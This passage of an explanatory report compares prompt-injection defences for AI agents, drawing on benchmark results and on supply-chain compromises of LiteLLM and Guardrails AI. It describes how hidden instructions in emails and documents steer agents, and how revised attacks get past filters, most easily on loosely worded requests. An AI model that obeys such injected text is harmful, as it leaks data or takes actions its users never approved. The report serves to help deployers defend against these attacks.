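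In the second security failure, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in LiteLLM in late April, within days of its disclosure, according to Paganini (2026) in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*. It was an SQL injection, a long-known type of flaw, in the code that checks customers' keys. Parameterised queries would have prevented it.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a version containing malware that stole passwords and keys. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces this to a key that the company had accidentally published in May. The company removed the file containing it but didn't cancel the key. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon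 credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. By late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and customers with LiteLLM's private enterprise version were not affected.

Guardrail software has had a similar problem. NVD, the American government's vulnerability database, records that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, a free framework for building guardrails. Researchers identified it within about two hours. The maintainers checked their records and found no requests from the malicious version to their systems, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package*. This is a small example of how logs help narrow down what an attacker reached. None of these reports measures how much time logs saved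 or how much damage they prevented.

Makers of guardrails may be no more careless than other programmers. On the same day in May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 other packages (LiteLLM, 2026). LiteLLM's incident reports describe its failures in unusual detail, including outages and a bug that doubled or tripled some customers' spending. Vendors that don't publish such reports may have just as many failures.

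Still, a buyer has to weigh this risk against the benefit. In the earlier example, the filter saved the publisher $8,000 a year as long as its access stayed the same. If the filter came with a gateway whose compromise would cost $500,000, a 1.6% chance of compromise each year would cancel that saving. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided both the October version of LiteLLM and the malicious version of Guardrails AI, because others found them within hours. But a company that always waits will also install urgent fixes late, such as the one for April's database flaw.

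### Filters against the alternatives

Two research groups have tested filters, permission limits and more robust designs on the same tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that involve shopping, managing software projects or everyday errands. The tasks take about seven steps on average, and the agent cannot plan them fully in advance. Each also requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The researchers combined the tasks with hidden attacks to make 560 cases, all using one well-known attack format with no revisions.

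The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a retrained model based on Llama.

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filter | 60% | 21% | 27% |
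| Progent | Permission rules, updated during the task | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Advance plan, with a checker that can amend it | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Fixed advance plan | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | Retrained model | 55% | 53% | 9% |

Several of the low attack success rates mean very little because the defenses also interfered with the agent's ordinary work. Protect AI's filter and CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but they had this problem. The two strictest filters couldn't distinguish a shop's request to log in from an attacker's instruction, so they removed text the agent needed. PromptGuard 2 didn't interfere until an attack appeared. It then discarded the whole text that contained the attack, and the agent completed 21% of its tasks instead of 56%. An attacker may still be able to stop such an agent from working, even without being able to make it steal anything.

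DRIFT offered the best protection of any defence that left GPT-4o able to do a reasonable amount of work, but it still stopped the model from completing more than two-fifths of the tasks. Some of the researchers who built the benchmark also developed DRIFT and PIGuard, though PIGuard's poor result suggests that they did not design the test to favour their own tools.

Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise in the table, and Li and colleagues recommend that approach over the others. But they used a fixed attack. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, attackers who adapted beat the same kind of model in 96% of scenarios.

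The choice of underlying model also mattered more than one of the filters. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 38% of the time against GPT-4o and 12% against Claude Sonnet 3.5, which also completed slightly more tasks. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude would have cut successful attacks by 69%, compared with 28% for adding PromptGuard 2 to GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the gaps between current models in Gray Swan's tests are at least as wide. Deployers who can change models should compare models before filters.

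### What happens when the attacker can revise

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *AutoDojo*, using an attacker that adapted. Their software had six rounds to improve each attack, and its only feedback was how often the attack had succeeded. This attacker is much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used, and closer to someone who sends emails and waits to see what happens.

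On GPT-4o-mini, 52% of the revised attacks succeeded without any defence. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the revised ones succeeded against it. The success rate rose from 7% to 15% against Protect AI's filter and from 3% to 6% against DRIFT. Against Progent, it was 8%.

The permission rules also disrupted less work. The filters from PIGuard and Protect AI cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, whereas Progent lowered the completion rate by at most seven percentage points. Progent stopped most work in the previous table, and the difference is probably due to this comparison's shorter tasks and fewer tools. Rules for a narrow job are easier to get right, and Li and colleagues found that Progent's mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

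Ma and colleagues then sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open. In the most precise requests, the user named the action and every detail. In others, the user left details to a document, for example by asking the agent to pay whatever a bill says. In the loosest, the user asked the agent to do whatever some outside text required, such as everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard, the revised attacks succeeded in 17% of cases for the most precise requests and 54% for the loosest. If the user has already told the agent to act on what it reads, an attacker doesn't need to write anything that looks like an instruction. With Progent or DRIFT, the attacks succeeded in at most 11% of cases in each of the three groups.

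In one other test, adding warnings to an agent's instructions, which is free, stopped more attacks than guard classifiers did. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. In selected cases in which attacks often worked, 58% of attacks succeeded without a defence, about 44% with a guard classifier and 14% with the added warnings, though some models completed less of their work with the warnings. The classifiers were designed for chat safety, so better injection filters might have stopped more attacks. The warnings would probably work less well against a determined attacker, since adaptive attacks have broken other defences of this kind.

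### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL removes the attacker's influence over which actions the agent takes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design, which uses two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads untrusted text but has no tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks rules before every tool call.

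In Maria's case, the printer's sentence would reach only the second model. It might distort the summary, but it couldn't add a booking.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends on the tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office and travel tasks, while completing a comparable number of tasks. Ma and colleagues also found it the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but on four of their five models it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence did. With CaMeL, none of the four models tested in *AgentDyn* completed any of its open-ended tasks.

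These results are compatible because the benchmarks test different kinds of tasks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, while all of *AgentDyn*'s do. Summarising mail, filing invoices and looking up orders are closer to most of AgentDojo's tasks. Maria's request to "sort out the book fair" is closer to *AgentDyn*'s, because nobody can list the steps before reading the organisers' emails.

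CaMeL also requires someone to document the form of each tool's output in advance, because the first model has to write its plan before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, calls this a modest job that is done once for each set of tools. That is probably fair for a publisher with a mail program and a calendar, but it may not be for a company with hundreds of internal tools.

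### Permissions and approval

Most deployers can get part of this protection without redesigning anything. Red Hat recommends that no agent combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. SRLabs lists nearly the same three conditions for a damaging injection. Willison (2025), writing about EchoLeak, calls that combination the "lethal trifecta".

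Narrower permissions mainly reduce the damage per success in the formula. In the publisher's $2 million leak, an assistant that could look up only one reader at a time might have given the attacker a few dozen records. If investigators and lawyers still cost $100,000, the damage would be 95% lower. A filter would have to stop 95% of otherwise successful attacks to save as much. The narrower permission would also limit the damage however the attacker worded the email.

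The drawback is that writing the rules takes work. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, note that people normally have to define by hand which inputs each tool may accept, and can't list every legitimate one. They propose software that records what an agent does during a trial period and derives rules from those records. This saves work, but it assumes that no attack happens during the trial, and the records may miss a legitimate task that comes up once a year.

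Human approval is useful where a rule would block or allow too much. The assistant could prepare a booking and wait for Maria to confirm it. If outsiders request five bookings a week and each takes her ten seconds to check, she spends about 43 minutes a year checking them. The same safeguard would be impractical for an agent that takes dozens of steps per task, and somebody who confirms hundreds of harmless actions will probably stop reading them. It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for payments, messages to outsiders and other actions that are hard to undo.

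The comparisons above don't show much about how well user approval works. In *AgentDyn*, the agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers instructed them not to. The test therefore excluded a protection that many deployers could use. Approval wouldn't have helped against EchoLeak, though, because Copilot's answer carried the data out, with no separate action to confirm. Microsoft's repairs reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from reading outside messages, which limits its permissions.

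### When another layer is worth buying

The argument for defence in depth is that several layers of protection can work well together even if none is good on its own. If a model obeys 2% of malicious emails, a filter misses 20% of those, and permissions make 90% of the rest harmless, only one email in 2,500 does damage. The filter costs $80 for a million short checks, and a vendor can update it in a day, while a developer can take weeks to retrain a model. The filter also forces attackers to make more attempts, which gives staff more chances to notice them. The 54 templates suggest that many real attackers may never revise their attacks.

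This multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. The rewording that gets an email past the filter may also get the model to follow the email's instructions. McKenzie and colleagues usually got past layered filters that had stopped every standard attack. Adding limits on the assistant's permissions protects better than adding a second filter, because an attacker can't use clever wording to make a calendar program grant access that the assistant doesn't have.

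The case for layered defenses is strongest when an agent faces many casual attackers, has limited access that won't grow, and does work that the filter seldom interrupts. One example is a shop's customer service assistant that can look up only one order at a time, particularly if the shop has staff who read the alerts. In that setting, the filter reduces the share of attacks that succeed without changing how much damage each successful attack does.

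The argument against buying is that it can give people false confidence. A manager who reads that a product detects 98% of attacks is unlikely to find out if the figure is wrong, since a year without known incidents is almost as likely with a useless filter. The company then decides, because it bought the product, that its agent is safe enough to connect to the customer database. Sensible people can reach this conclusion, because they bought what official guidance recommends and the figures they were given may be accurate for the test that produced them.

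The extra access would also tend to be the kind that filters protect least well. A company that trusts its agent more will give it looser requests, and with PIGuard the revised attacks succeeded about three times as often on the loosest requests as on the most precise ones. If the share of attacks that succeed triples and the damage from each success grows tenfold, the expected loss is 30 times as high. The filter would have to stop about 97% of otherwise successful attacks to bring the loss back to its original level.

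This danger is greatest when approval for wider access depends on buying the product, and when the agent combines private data, outside text and a way to send things out, especially at a small company with nobody to read the logs. Such a company can protect itself by deciding what the agent may access as if there were no filter, which is how the NCSC's David C already assesses the danger. Maria's publisher might then let the assistant propose bookings but not confirm them, and give it no access to the customer database. If the publisher still wants a filter, the main thing to check is how many of its authors' emails the filter blocks.
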